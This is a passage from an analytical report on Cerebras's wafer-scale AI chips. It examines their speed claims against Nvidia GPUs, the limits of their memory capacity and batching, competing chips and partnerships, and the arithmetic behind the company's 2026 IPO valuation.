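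Power and cooling also required new designs. The WSE-3 uses about 23 kilowatts, according to *Token Arena* (2026), a set of tests of AI services. The wafer produces no more heat per unit of area than a B200, which uses about one kilowatt, but getting that much power into one piece of silicon, and the heat out, is difficult. If the power came in from the edges, it would have to cross the wafer to reach the middle, and one fault on the way could shut down a large area. Cerebras instead delivers power and water cooling evenly over the surface. It also had to find packaging materials that let the silicon expand as it warms up, because a wafer 21.5 centimetres wide expands much more than a small chip.

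### Checking the comparison with Nvidia's B200

Cerebras compared the WSE-3 with Nvidia's B200 in four ways. The arithmetic is correct in all four, but the figures don't all measure the same part of the B200, which consists of two chips in one package with memory stacks beside them.

| Cerebras's claim | What it counts for the B200 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 58 times larger | One of the two chips, about 800 mm² | The second chip; the wafer has 29 times the area of both |
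| 19 times more transistors | Both chips, 208 billion transistors | Nothing important |
| 250 times more on-chip memory | About 176 megabytes on the chips | 192 gigabytes of off-chip memory |
| 2,625 times more memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes a second from off-chip memory | The faster memory on the chips |

The two memory claims are the most misleading when read together. The first compares the wafer's capacity with only the B200's small on-chip memory, and the second compares its speed with only the B200's large off-chip memory. An investor could conclude that the wafer's memory is both far larger and far faster. The memory in which the wafer normally stores a model is 2,625 times faster than the memory the B200 uses for this, but holds less than a quarter as much.

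The comparison is between one wafer and one B200 package, although the wafer has 29 times as much silicon and uses about 23 times as much power. The wafer still has about 90 times the bandwidth per square millimetre, so its advantage comes from its design as well as its size.

The WSE-3's advantage in computing power is only about proportional to its size. Cerebras rates the chip at 125 petaflops, or 125 quadrillion operations a second, in the favourable case where it can skip many multiplications by zero. On the same assumption, the B200 reaches about 4.5 petaflops, so the wafer has about 28 times the computing power with 29 times the area.

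### Why 2,625 times the bandwidth gives 15 times the speed

Cerebras wrote in a diagram that its 2,625-fold bandwidth advantage resulted in answers up to 15 times faster, so most of the bandwidth advantage did not translate into speed.

Cloud companies can reduce the wafer's bandwidth advantage by dividing a large model's weights among several GPUs, which all read their parts at the same time. Eight B200s read 64 terabytes a second, which raises the limit for the 70-gigabyte model to 914 tokens a second and cuts the wafer's advantage to a factor of 328. Cerebras doesn't get the same benefit from adding wafers. A model works through its weights in layers, and according to *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Cerebras puts successive layers on successive wafers. Only one wafer at a time works on a given token, so extra wafers make room for a larger model but don't make it faster.

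Much more of the advantage disappears because reading the weights isn't the only thing that takes time. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate the time for each token as:

time per token = the longer of computing time and reading time + waiting time

The waiting happens because many processors share the work on each layer and must combine their results before they can continue. Davies and his co-authors, who work at Nvidia, assume that this happens three times per layer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers, so it would wait 240 times for each token. They assume that each wait takes 0.2 microseconds (millionths of a second) in a group of up to about 16 chips, and 0.8 microseconds on an imaginary wafer-sized chip. Applying those delays to the earlier example, and leaving out computing time, gives:

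| | Eight B200s | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 70 gigabytes | 1,094 microseconds | 3 microseconds |
| Waiting 240 times | 48 microseconds | 192 microseconds |
| Total per token | 1,142 microseconds | 195 microseconds |
| Tokens per second | 876 | about 5,100 |

On these assumptions, 328 times the bandwidth makes answers only about six times faster. The wafer has almost eliminated the reading time, so doubling its bandwidth would save less than 1% of the total time. The exact result depends on the assumed delays. The GPU delay is optimistic because it comes from other fast hardware, and a longer one would increase the wafer's lead.

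Real wafers also fall short of their theoretical bandwidth. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, compared Cerebras's previous chip, the WSE-2, with Nvidia's A100, a chip from the same manufacturing generation. The paper put the wafer's theoretical bandwidth advantage over GPUs at 7,000 times. In tests, the wafer was up to 606 times faster at the multiplication that takes up most of the time when a model writes an answer, and 32 and 39 times faster at running two complete models.

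The researchers traced the first drop to cores that could not fully overlap reading with computing, idle cores near the edges, and the time data took to cross the wafer. They attributed the second partly to Cerebras's less developed software and partly to each core's small memory, which forced the researchers to spread the layers over different areas of the wafer. While one area worked on a token, others waited, which cut the use of the chip to a fifth. On the smaller model, the A100 reached about 60% of the speed its bandwidth allows, but the wafer reached only about 0.2%.

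Later tests by independent researchers found smaller leads over newer GPUs. Golden and colleagues found that a machine with a WSE-3 was 4.4 times faster per token than an H100 on a model with 8 billion parameters. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Edinburgh and Microsoft, compared the WSE-3 with Nvidia's H200 on four models. The wafers generated answers 4.5 to 7.0 times faster for each user, although the researchers projected the results for the two larger models from tests of parts of those models.

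These results are compatible with Cerebras's figure of up to 15 times, because the researchers set up the GPUs to serve one user as fast as possible. A commercial cloud service usually shares its GPUs among many customers to save money, which slows each answer. Cerebras's own software may also be better than the researchers'. Cerebras also helps customers train small "draft" models, which predict several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them all in one pass, though GPU services can use the same technique. The factor of 15 therefore probably reflects how cloud companies run their GPUs as well as the difference between the chips.

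### What the fast memory costs

The wafer's main weakness is its capacity. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits each:

500 GB ÷ 44 GB = 11.4, so at least 12 wafers

Three B200s, with 576 gigabytes of memory in total, could hold the same weights. At eight bits per parameter, the model would need at least 23 wafers. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because any of the weights may be used for the next token and all of them have to stay in memory.

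The real number of wafers can be much higher. In the MeshRT tests, the 120-billion-parameter model needed eight wafers, although by this arithmetic it would have fitted on two. A 20-billion-parameter model needed four, although its weights would have filled only about a quarter of one. Each core had to keep a complete copy of its program in its 48 kilobytes of memory, which left much less room for the model. If the trillion-parameter model also needed four times the minimum, it would take 48 wafers. Cerebras may use less memory for its own programs, but it did not tell IPO investors how many wafers its largest models require.

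The number of wafers each copy of a model needs affects how much OpenAI's 750-megawatt order can deliver. A CS-3, the machine that holds one wafer, can use up to 27 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts would run about 28,000 of them even if cooling the buildings took no power. That is enough for about 2,300 copies of a trillion-parameter model if each copy needs 12 wafers, or fewer than 600 if each needs 48.

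The model also needs working memory. As it reads a prompt and writes an answer, it saves intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. Davies and colleagues calculate that, for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama, one user with 64,000 tokens of text needs 15.75 gigabytes of this memory, more than a third of what a wafer holds. Serving 32 such users would take 881 gigabytes including the weights, which would fill about 20 wafers, compared with five B200s.

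They also concluded that a wafer-sized chip could not serve even a 70-billion-parameter model with 128,000 tokens of text. This result doesn't apply directly to Cerebras, because the hypothetical wafer had only 11 gigabytes of memory and they limited how many chips could share the work. But limited memory is still a real problem, and it gets worse as people give models longer documents and larger codebases.

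Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that relying on SRAM alone was plausible a decade ago, but that language models soon became too large for it. They point out that Cerebras later had to add external memory, which can hold far larger models than a wafer can. Both work at Google, which designs competing chips.

Storing the weights in external memory gives up the wafer's main advantage, however, because they must again travel to the chip for each token. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for estimating the performance of AI hardware, includes an example with a 360-gigabyte model. Cerebras has not published the external memory's speed, so the example assumes 1.2 terabytes a second. At that speed, one user would get a token every 300 milliseconds, 14 times slower than with five H100s. External memory works better in training,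 where the chip can use each weight for many tokens before it fetches the next. To generate answers quickly, Cerebras has to keep the weights on the wafers and use as many wafers as the model requires.

### Serving many users at once

GPUs can make up for slow memory by batching, which means using each weight they read for many users' tokens before reading the next one. If a B200 serves 32 users together, its limit for the 70-gigabyte model is still 114 tokens a second per user, but its total limit rises to about 3,700. Because the GPU has plenty of spare computing power, the extra tokens add little time until it runs short of computing power or working memory.

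Slow memory therefore limits the speed of each answer much more than the total number of answers. Cerebras has the greatest advantage when a customer will pay for speed, as a programmer waiting for code might. It has much less to offer a company that wants to summarise a million documents overnight as cheaply as possible.

Batching is also harder on a wafer. Users' answers end at different times, and a GPU can look up in shared memory which ones are still running. The wafer has no shared memory, and sending each change to 900,000 cores takes time. Earlier software avoided this by keeping a batch together until its longest answer was finished, which wasted 45% to 68% of the computing with eight users. MeshRT built the handling of such changes into each core's program. This added less than 10% to the time per token and, together with other improvements, raised the wafer's total output by 6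 to 56 times.

With that software, they compared eight wafers with 160 H200s, which use about the same power, on GPT-OSS-120B. These are projected speeds in tokens per second:

| | Eight wafers | 160 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Set up for speed: each user | 1,647 | 276 |
| Set up for speed: all users | 58,305 | 5,523 |
| Set up for total output: each user | 564 | 107 |
| Set up for total output: all users | 158,701 | 137,536 |

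Batching raised the GPUs' total output by a factor of 25 and the wafers' by a factor of 2.7. The wafers still produced slightly more in total and served each user five times faster. This is a strong result for Cerebras, but the GPUs were H200s, which are older than the B200 and have 60% of its bandwidth. On one of the other models, the wafers' total output was 58% of the GPUs'.

These tests used only about 4,000 tokens of text per user. Golden and colleagues modelled a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 128,000 tokens. Cerebras had the best combination of speed and energy use for small batches, but other chips overtook it as the batches grew. One would expect this if working memory is the wafer's tightest limit.

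Cerebras also needs to keep its machines busy. Golden's group measured a real machine and found that it used 80% of its maximum power when idle, compared with about 20% for GPUs. They estimated that the machine had to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy use per token of a group of 32 H100s. Customers who want instant answers make this harder, because the company must keep machines free for the busiest hours.

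### Reading the prompt on one chip and answering on another

Processing a prompt differs from writing an answer because the chip has all the prompt's tokens at the start. It can therefore read each weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. Computing power then limits the speed, and the wafer has no more computing power per unit of area than a GPU.

Cerebras told investors that its chip "would be the fastest at both" stages, with a bigger lead in writing answers. Independent results don't support the claim for reading prompts. In the MeshRT tests, GPUs set up for speed read a single user's prompt 1.3 to 2.3 times faster than the wafers did. With both set up for total output and given the same power, the GPUs read 9 to 22 times as many tokens. Better software might narrow the gap, but the two have similar computing power per square millimetre, so the wafer is unlikely to gain a large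 lead.

The solution is to run each stage on a different chip. In their March 2026 term sheet, Cerebras and Amazon planned to use Amazon's Trainium3 chips to read prompts and CS-3 machines to write answers. Other companies already separate the two stages, but usually use the same type of chip for both. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, for example, used ten times as many machines for writing answers as for reading prompts, according to Davies and colleagues.

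The MeshRT speeds for GPT-OSS-120B give an idea of the benefit. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the times would be:

| | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s only | 0.07 seconds | 1.81 seconds | 1.88 seconds |
| Wafers only | 0.13 seconds | 0.30 seconds | 0.43 seconds |
| H200s, then wafers | 0.07 seconds | 0.30 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

The user would hardly notice the difference between the last two rows. The main gain is for Cerebras, whose wafers would otherwise spend about 30% of their time processing prompts, which a GPU does better. With the prompts processed elsewhere, the same wafers could generate more answers. The gain would be greater for long prompts with short answers. If the answer to the same prompt were shorter than about 19 tokens, the H200s alone would finish before the wafers alone.

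Cerebras expected the system with Amazon to produce five times as many tokens from the same amount of hardware. It did not describe the prompts and answers used for that estimate, and the benefit depends heavily on both.

Splitting the work also adds a step, because the first chip must send its saved results to the second before the answer can begin. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama and a 64,000-token prompt, those results total 15.75 gigabytes. Sending them over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second would take about 0.3 seconds, roughly the time a wafer writing 1,600 tokens a second needs to produce a 500-token answer. The machines can reduce some of this delay by sending each layer's results as soon as they are ready, but the wafers still need room to store them.

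## How the speed claim stands against Nvidia and other rivals

Cerebras's pitch to investors depended on four claims: that customers will pay extra for faster answers, that its wafer-sized chips produce answers much faster than other chips, that rivals can't catch up soon, and that Cerebras can build enough machines. All four have to be true, because customers' willingness to pay for speed is worth little to Cerebras if they can get that speed from Nvidia or if Cerebras has no machines to offer them.

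At an event that Burke recounts, Feldman compared AI with web search, asking, "How big is the market for slow search?" He predicted that fast inference would likewise grow from a niche into most of the market. He told The Wall Street Journal that his chips generated answers up to 25 times faster than GPUs, and that Cerebras had taken OpenAI's fast-inference business from Nvidia.

### Whether customers will pay for speed

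The best evidence that buyers will pay more for speed comes from a rival's customers. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a "fast mode" of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast, according to *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its own AI budget on the fast mode in April 2026, and many of its engineers refused to switch to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no such mode. The firm's AI spending peaked at an annual rate of $10 million, so it is hardly typical, but Cerebras needs customers like it.

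Faster writing helps less when an AI agent has to wait for something else. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) gives the example of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who went through 24 debugging patches and 18 restarts to reach a one-line fix. Suppose an agent spends five minutes writing code and five minutes running tests. Writing 15 times faster would cut the job from 10 minutes to five minutes and 20 seconds, making it less than twice as fast.

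Cerebras reported a larger gain on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional office work. According to its blog post *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished the tasks 5.6 times faster on Cerebras machines than in its standard mode. Those tasks presumably involve less waiting than debugging an operating system.

Customers who want speed, however, may not need a wafer-scale chip. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) attributes fast modes to ordinary GPUs serving fewer users at once, which makes each answer faster and each token more expensive. If Anthropic's fast mode works this way, its success is evidence that customers will pay for speed and that GPUs can provide some of it.

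### What the speed tests measured

Cerebras supplied most of the published figures for its own machines. ABI Research puts the speed of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at roughly 1,000 tokens a second. Nvidia reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that measures AI services, tested Nvidia's competing product, the Groq 3 LPX.

| Model | Machine or service | Tokens per second for one user | Origin of the figure |
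|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | Cerebras |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | about 1,000 | ABI Research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | Cerebras |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | Anthropic | about 70 | SemiAnalysis |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | Anthropic | about 40 | SemiAnalysis |

These figures can't rank the chips, because the models differ greatly in size. The 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol matters most to investors, because Sol was one of OpenAI's leading models and customers pay the most for such models. Cerebras said this was 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, based on speeds measured by Artificial Analysis. That implies about 68 and 150 tokens a second for the Claude models.

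Cerebras also timed GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. GPT-5.6 Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable 5 took seven times as long. This test compares the models as well as the chips, because one model may write much more reasoning than the other before it answers. The GDP-Val result is a fairer measure of the hardware, since Cerebras used the same model on both sides of the comparison.

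### Cost, total output and long requests

A single-user speed test doesn't measure how many users a machine can serve or what each answer costs. Xie and colleagues estimated that the parts for a CS-3 and its supporting computer cost about $450,000. They calculated that a buyer could get five racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the price of 24 CS-3s. The racks hold about 100 terabytes of memory, compared with about one terabyte on the wafers in the 24 CS-3s. GPUs can use the extra memory to serve more people and handle longer texts.

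Speed sells best for coding agents, whose requests are often long. SemiAnalysis collected about 432,000 of these requests and found a median length of about 96,000 tokens. Almost half were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026. Cerebras had designed the service around an average of 64,000.

The largest model in regular use on that service was GPT-OSS-120B, though Cerebras offered previews of models with up to 355 billion parameters. Cerebras had never offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, two of the most popular open models of 2025. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras machines in August, which showed that wafers could run a leading model, but the cost remained high. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimated in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 20 Cerebras systems to handle texts of a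 million tokens. They estimated that serving 256 requests at once would take about 40 systems, costing more than $20 million. They expected OpenAI to save memory by limiting GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras to 256,000 tokens.

### How rivals responded

In December 2025 Nvidia made a deal worth about $20 billion to license technology and hire staff from Groq, a start-up whose chips also keep a model's weights in SRAM. The deal led to the Groq 3 LPX, which Nvidia designed to work alongside its newest GPUs, called Rubin. For example, the GPUs can process a prompt and the LPX can then generate the answer.

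Each Groq chip has 500 megabytes of memory. Burke calculated that a two-trillion-parameter model would need 2,000 Groq chips or 23 Cerebras wafers. Either would provide about 1,000 gigabytes, which is enough for the weights at four bits each but leaves no room for users' text. Groq's design spreads the model across far more chips, and each transfer of data between chips takes time.

Each Groq chip, though, can send and receive 1,200 gigabytes a second, eight times as much as a whole CS-3 wafer. Cerebras can't easily close this gap, because TSMC prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer. Any connection circuits added for the edge would appear in all 84 copies, and most would be useless in the middle of the wafer.

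In the Artificial Analysis test, Nvidia's product ran in the same speed class as Cerebras's on a text of 100,000 tokens, a length that strains the wafer's memory. But the model tested, Gemma 4, has only 31 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about models large enough to need thousands of Groq chips.

Ordinary GPUs are getting faster too. In SemiAnalysis's tests, a GB300 rack produced 20 times the output of Nvidia's older H100s at 40 tokens a second per user, and 100 times at 120. So Nvidia improved most in the fast service that Cerebras wants to dominate. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) examines TileRT, software that speeds up answers on Nvidia chips. According to SemiAnalysis, software of this kind can reach hundreds of tokens a second per user, though with unremarkable total output. The GPU's memory bandwidth still limits its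 speed, so the wafer will remain faster. But customers may decide that a few hundred tokens a second is enough.

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium store a model's weights in separate memory chips, as GPUs do, so they face a similar limit on the speed of each answer. Amazon chose to combine Trainium with Cerebras machines, and AMD is also a Cerebras partner. SambaNova, another start-up, competes directly for customers who want very fast answers.

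OpenAI may become the most important rival. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) found that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several open models. The comparison didn't include Cerebras, so it doesn't show that Jalapeño can match a wafer's speed. But Jalapeño gives OpenAI another option when it decides whether to buy more from Cerebras than the 750 megawatts it has committed to.

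### The Ultrafast report of October 2026

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI introduced Ultrafast, a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras machines. Only selected customers could use it at first, and Cerebras said access would expand as capacity grew.

On 1 October, Nvidia announced that OpenAI was running a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in Ultrafast mode on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, put Ultrafast at up to eight times the speed of Astra's standard mode. According to 杨's story on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*, CNBC also reported that OpenAI had chosen Nvidia for Ultrafast, but named the model as GPT-6.1 Sol. Cerebras's shares fell as investors feared that OpenAI was moving its work elsewhere.

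Altman replied on X that Friday that Cerebras was a close partner and that the two companies were still working together on speed. Analysts at Citi thought it was too early to conclude much from the choice. They expected the newest models to run first on OpenAI's internal chips and move to Cerebras later, and left their revenue forecasts through 2028 unchanged.

The Nvidia announcement doesn't establish that GPUs had caught up, because Nvidia didn't state the standard speed behind its "up to eight times" figure. Astra's standard mode would have to produce about 94 tokens a second for Ultrafast to match the 750 that Cerebras reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even then, the two models may differ in size. The announcement also doesn't change what OpenAI owes under its take-or-pay agreement.

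OpenAI sold a service under the same name on both Cerebras and Nvidia chips, which undermines Feldman's claim to have taken this business from Nvidia. OpenAI evidently considered GPUs fast enough for at least one of its premium products. Availability may have mattered as much as speed. Astra Ultrafast was open to developers and to eligible users of two OpenAI products, whereas Cerebras had begun with a small group because it was short of capacity.

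### What the CS-4 improves

Cerebras unveiled its next system, the CS-4, on 18 August and planned the first shipments for that quarter. The CS-4 holds three wafers in one rack and doubles the memory bandwidth of each to 43.2 petabytes a second. The chip has changed little from the WSE-3. ServeTheHome lists the same number of cores, 44 gigabytes of memory and 5-nanometre manufacturing process for both. Cerebras made the chip faster mostly by raising its clock speed from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz, according to Gear Live. It also cut the delay between wafers from five microseconds to two, which matters for models that span many wafers.

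Cerebras advertises the CS-4 as up to 30 times faster than GPUs. In their August article, Xie and colleagues thought this fair because they expected the CS-4 to generate nearly 4,000 tokens a second on leading models, compared with a realistic 100 on Blackwell GPUs. But they put the CS-3 at 2,000, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 750, presumably on CS-3s. If the CS-4 is about twice as fast as the CS-3, as their figures suggest, it would run that model at about 1,500 tokens a second, or 15 times their figure for GPUs. Cerebras itself promises over 1,000 for models with more than ten trillion parameters.

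Each wafer also uses nearly twice as much power, so Xie and colleagues expected at best a slight gain in performance per watt. Cerebras claims up to ten times the output per watt of the CS-3. Much of that gain probably comes from using other chips to process the prompts. Talpade (2026) reported in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that output per megawatt rose fivefold after AMD GPUs took over this work for GPT-OSS-120B. This measurement from a live service is more convincing than a projection, but it covered only a few hours on one day and included no absolute figures.

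Cerebras will find it harder to add memory to its chips, which went from 18 gigabytes to 40 and then 44. The memory is SRAM, which has almost stopped shrinking in newer manufacturing processes, so adding more would take up space that the wafer now uses for computing. Cerebras is exploring a second wafer of memory bonded to the first, but Xie and colleagues doubted the timing and feasibility because of the heat and mechanical stress. Nvidia plans to stack extra memory on a future Groq chip.

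### Whether Cerebras can build enough

TSMC makes all of Cerebras's wafers on a single 5-nanometre process. Burke warned that TSMC is converting 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre ones to supply Nvidia, which could leave Cerebras competing for shrinking capacity. The CS-4 stays on the 5-nanometre process, which prolongs this dependence but spares Cerebras the risk of changing processes while it tries to fill its largest order. Nearly all the wafers TSMC produces for Cerebras are usable.

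The wafer accounts for only about $20,000 of the $450,000 in parts. Vicor makes custom modules that deliver 25 kilowatts to each wafer, and Xie and colleagues believed these cost nearly as much as TSMC's share. No standard part would fit, so a delay at Vicor could hold up finished wafers. The CS-3 also needs cooling water at about 21°C, while Nvidia's racks can use water as warm as 45°C. Cerebras runs a large chilling plant at its Oklahoma site to cool the water, and many existing data centres would need similar equipment.

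Cerebras has tried to make the CS-4 easier to build and install. It has half as many components, and technicians can set up the power equipment first and slide the wafers in later. Cerebras may also need fewer wafers with the CS-4, because OpenAI ordered its computing by the megawatt. Xie and colleagues estimated roughly 43 kilowatts per wafer, so 750 megawatts would run about 17,000 wafers, compared with about 28,000 in CS-3s.

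Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) reported a tenfold expansion of manufacturing and 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity. By November Cerebras was planning for 700 megawatts. That was still less than it had promised OpenAI alone, although it can deliver some of that order as hardware for other sites.

Feldman responded to worries about supply by saying that Nvidia's customers also face long waits. Wheatley quoted him in November saying that long lead times and higher prices for GPUs created an opening for Cerebras. Its wafers don't need the stacked memory chips that GPUs use, which helps when memory is scarce. But each CS-3's supporting computer contains six terabytes of ordinary memory, and rising memory prices had already added about $100,000 to the estimated cost of a system.

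### Nvidia's software and the December partnership

Most AI developers write code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Sirois (2026), in *Why Cerebras' ... Raw Speed Is Still Falling Into Nvidia's Massive Software Trap*, argued that this reliance keeps customers with Nvidia even when another chip is faster. In a Futurum survey cited by Burke, 85.1% of respondents named Nvidia as a preferred supplier of AI chips and 11.9% named Cerebras.

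Cerebras largely avoids the problem when it rents out computing, because customers send text to its service and never program the wafer. The problem remains with OpenAI and other companies that run their own models. OpenAI's head of inference, Philippe Tillet, credited Nvidia's tools and documentation with making OpenAI's models very good at programming Nvidia GPUs. If AI systems write most of the software for chips, that skill could strengthen Nvidia's lead, or AI could make an unusual chip such as a wafer cheaper to support.

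On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multiyear partnership. Nvidia's GB300 racks will process prompts, Cerebras's CS-3s will generate answers, and Nvidia's Dynamo software will coordinate them. The companies plan to add Rubin GPUs, the CS-4 and the CS-5 in 2027. Barron's said the deal turned Cerebras's biggest threat into an ally, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026).

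The wafer needs such a partner even more than its 125-petaflop rating suggests. That rating is based on skipping seven of every eight multiplications, while Nvidia's comparable figures are based on skipping one in two. Without skipping any, a WSE-3 reaches 15.6 petaflops and an Nvidia B200 about 2.25, so the wafer has about seven times the B200's computing power with 29 times the silicon.

A drawback of combining two kinds of chip is that the buyer must decide how many of each to install before knowing how customers' requests will change. Operators can't move spare wafers to other work, but Nvidia says they can move spare GPUs.

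The partnership lets customers try Cerebras without abandoning Nvidia's GPUs or software, which weakens one of the main objections to the company. But Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that the announcement included no benchmarks, power figures or named customers. Nvidia can also still offer its Groq chips for the same job. It described the combined system as serving the "premium range" of the inference market, a much smaller ambition than Feldman's comparison with search implied.

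## What the company was worth and the warnings of a bubble

The price investors paid in May made sense only if Cerebras could grow to many times its 2025 size. The growth needed depends on the company's total value at that price, and published valuations differed by billions of dollars. On 4 May, Quartz's *AI chipmaker Cerebras is kicking off its IPO roadshow* (2026) valued the company at up to $26.6 billion, using a share price of $125. On the same day, Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems sets terms for $3.4 billion IPO* (2026) valued it at $35.7 billion, using a lower share price of $120.

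### Why one share price gave two valuations

Quartz multiplied the price by the number of shares that would exist right after the offering. Renaissance Capital calculated a fully diluted valuation, which also counts shares that could come into existence later through options, stock awards and warrants. The same two methods give these results for the prices at which the shares actually sold:

| Share price | 215.1 million outstanding shares | About 305 million diluted shares |
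|---|---|---|
| $185.00 (offer price) | $39.8 billion | $56.4 billion |
| $311.07 (first close) | $66.9 billion | $94.9 billion |
| $350.00 (opening price) | $75.3 billion | $106.8 billion |

News outlets used both methods, often without saying which. The Information valued Cerebras at $56 billion at the offer price. For the close a day later, Bloomberg reported $67 billion, while GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO* reported about $95 billion. Comparing Bloomberg's figure with The Information's would suggest that the company gained about 20% in a day, but its shares rose 68%.

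Comparisons with earlier funding rounds can also be misleading. Morningstar described the $56.4 billion valuation as more than double the $23 billion of three months earlier. It was about 2.5 times as high, but the share price had risen by a factor of only 2.1, from $89.01 to $185. The rest of the increase came from a larger number of shares, including the 30 million just sold to the public.

Cerebras listed the potential shares one by one in the prospectus, so anyone could rebuild the diluted count:

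| Item | Shares | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the base offering | 215.1 million | Nothing |
| Employees' options | 28.4 million | Employees pay an average of $4.97 a share |
| Employees' stock units | 15.7 million | Employees stay long enough |
| Founders' performance awards | 9.0 million | Cerebras meets market-based targets |
| OpenAI's warrant | 33.4 million | OpenAI takes 2 gigawatts of computing |
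| Non-voting shares issued in early 2026 | 3.7 million | Nothing |
| Amazon's warrant | 2.7 million | Amazon spends enough and pays $100 a share |
| Total | 308.0 million | |

Without Amazon's warrant, the total is 305.3 million, almost exactly the count behind the published diluted figures.

Most of the additions were close to certain. Employees with options at $4.97 would almost surely exercise them, and the 3.7 million non-voting shares already existed. Those shares were missing from the 215.1 million only because Cerebras started from its end-of-December share count, so the lower valuation was out of date before trading began.

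Even the diluted count leaves out 46.2 million shares that Cerebras had reserved for future employee awards and purchases, because the company hadn't yet promised them to anyone. It will probably issue many of them over time.

OpenAI's warrant is the hardest item to count, because OpenAI would receive only about 18.8 million of the 33.4 million shares for the committed 750 megawatts. Leaving out the other 14.6 million reduces the diluted share count to about 290 million and the value at the offer price to $53.7 billion. Leaving out the founders' awards as well reduces the value to about $52 billion.

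An investor can reasonably treat the warrant either way, as long as revenue is treated the same way. If the investor counts all the shares, the revenue should include the roughly $33 billion that OpenAI would pay for the extra 1.25 gigawatts at the current price, and if it includes only the committed $20 billion, the 14.6 million shares should be left out. Expecting revenue from 2 gigawatts but valuing the company on its outstanding shares is a worse mistake, because it ignores about 90 million shares.

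### How the price compared with sales

Cerebras had no operating profit, so investors mostly compared its value with its revenue. Its diluted shares were worth 111 times its 2025 revenue of $510 million at the offer price, 209 times at the opening price and 186 times at the first close. Barchart (2026) also gave a multiple of 186 for the first close, and put Nvidia at 26.4 times sales and AMD at 21.1.

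The Wall Street Journal calculated that Cerebras was worth 134 times its revenue at that close, according to the Miami Herald's *Cerebras stock faces 10% drop reality check after massive IPO debut*. That multiple matches a share count made up of the outstanding shares plus the 4.5 million from the over-allotment option. Even on this lower share count, Cerebras was about five times as expensive as Nvidia relative to revenue, although Nvidia's sales were growing about as fast, by roughly 75% a year. Investors must have expected Cerebras to keep up that pace for much longer or to grow faster.

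The backlog gave them some grounds for this, as it was due to bring in about $5.3 billion a year in 2028 and 2029. The offer price valued the company at 11 times that amount, and the first close at 18 times. These multiples look much more ordinary, but they depend on Cerebras delivering on time.

Cerebras's price-to-earnings ratio was of no use in valuing the company, because the earnings came from the cancelled share sale to G42, not from the business. *This New AI Stock Is Down 35% Since IPO* (Paul, 2026) reports that Stocktwits put the ratio at 182 in June, compared with 31 for Nvidia.

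### What Cerebras would have to earn by 2030

An investor can also start from the share price and work out what Cerebras has to achieve to justify it. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Buyers want a return of 12% a year, all of it from a higher share price. Between mid-May 2026 and the end of 2030, the price then has to rise by a factor of 1.69.
- The 305 million diluted shares grow by 2% a year, to 334 million, because Cerebras continues to pay its staff partly in shares.
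- At the end of 2030, investors pay 25 times that year's net profit, somewhat less than they paid for Nvidia in June 2026.
- By then Cerebras has spent the cash it raised, has no net debt and has not sold more shares to raise money.

The revenue it needs in 2030 is then:

share price × 1.69 × 334 million ÷ (25 × net profit margin)

At the offer price, the company would have to be worth about $104.5 billion at the end of 2030 and earn $4.2 billion that year. If it kept 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would need $16.7 billion in revenue. Other prices and margins give:

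| Share price | 15% margin | 25% margin | 35% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $185.00 | $27.9 billion | $16.7 billion | $11.9 billion |
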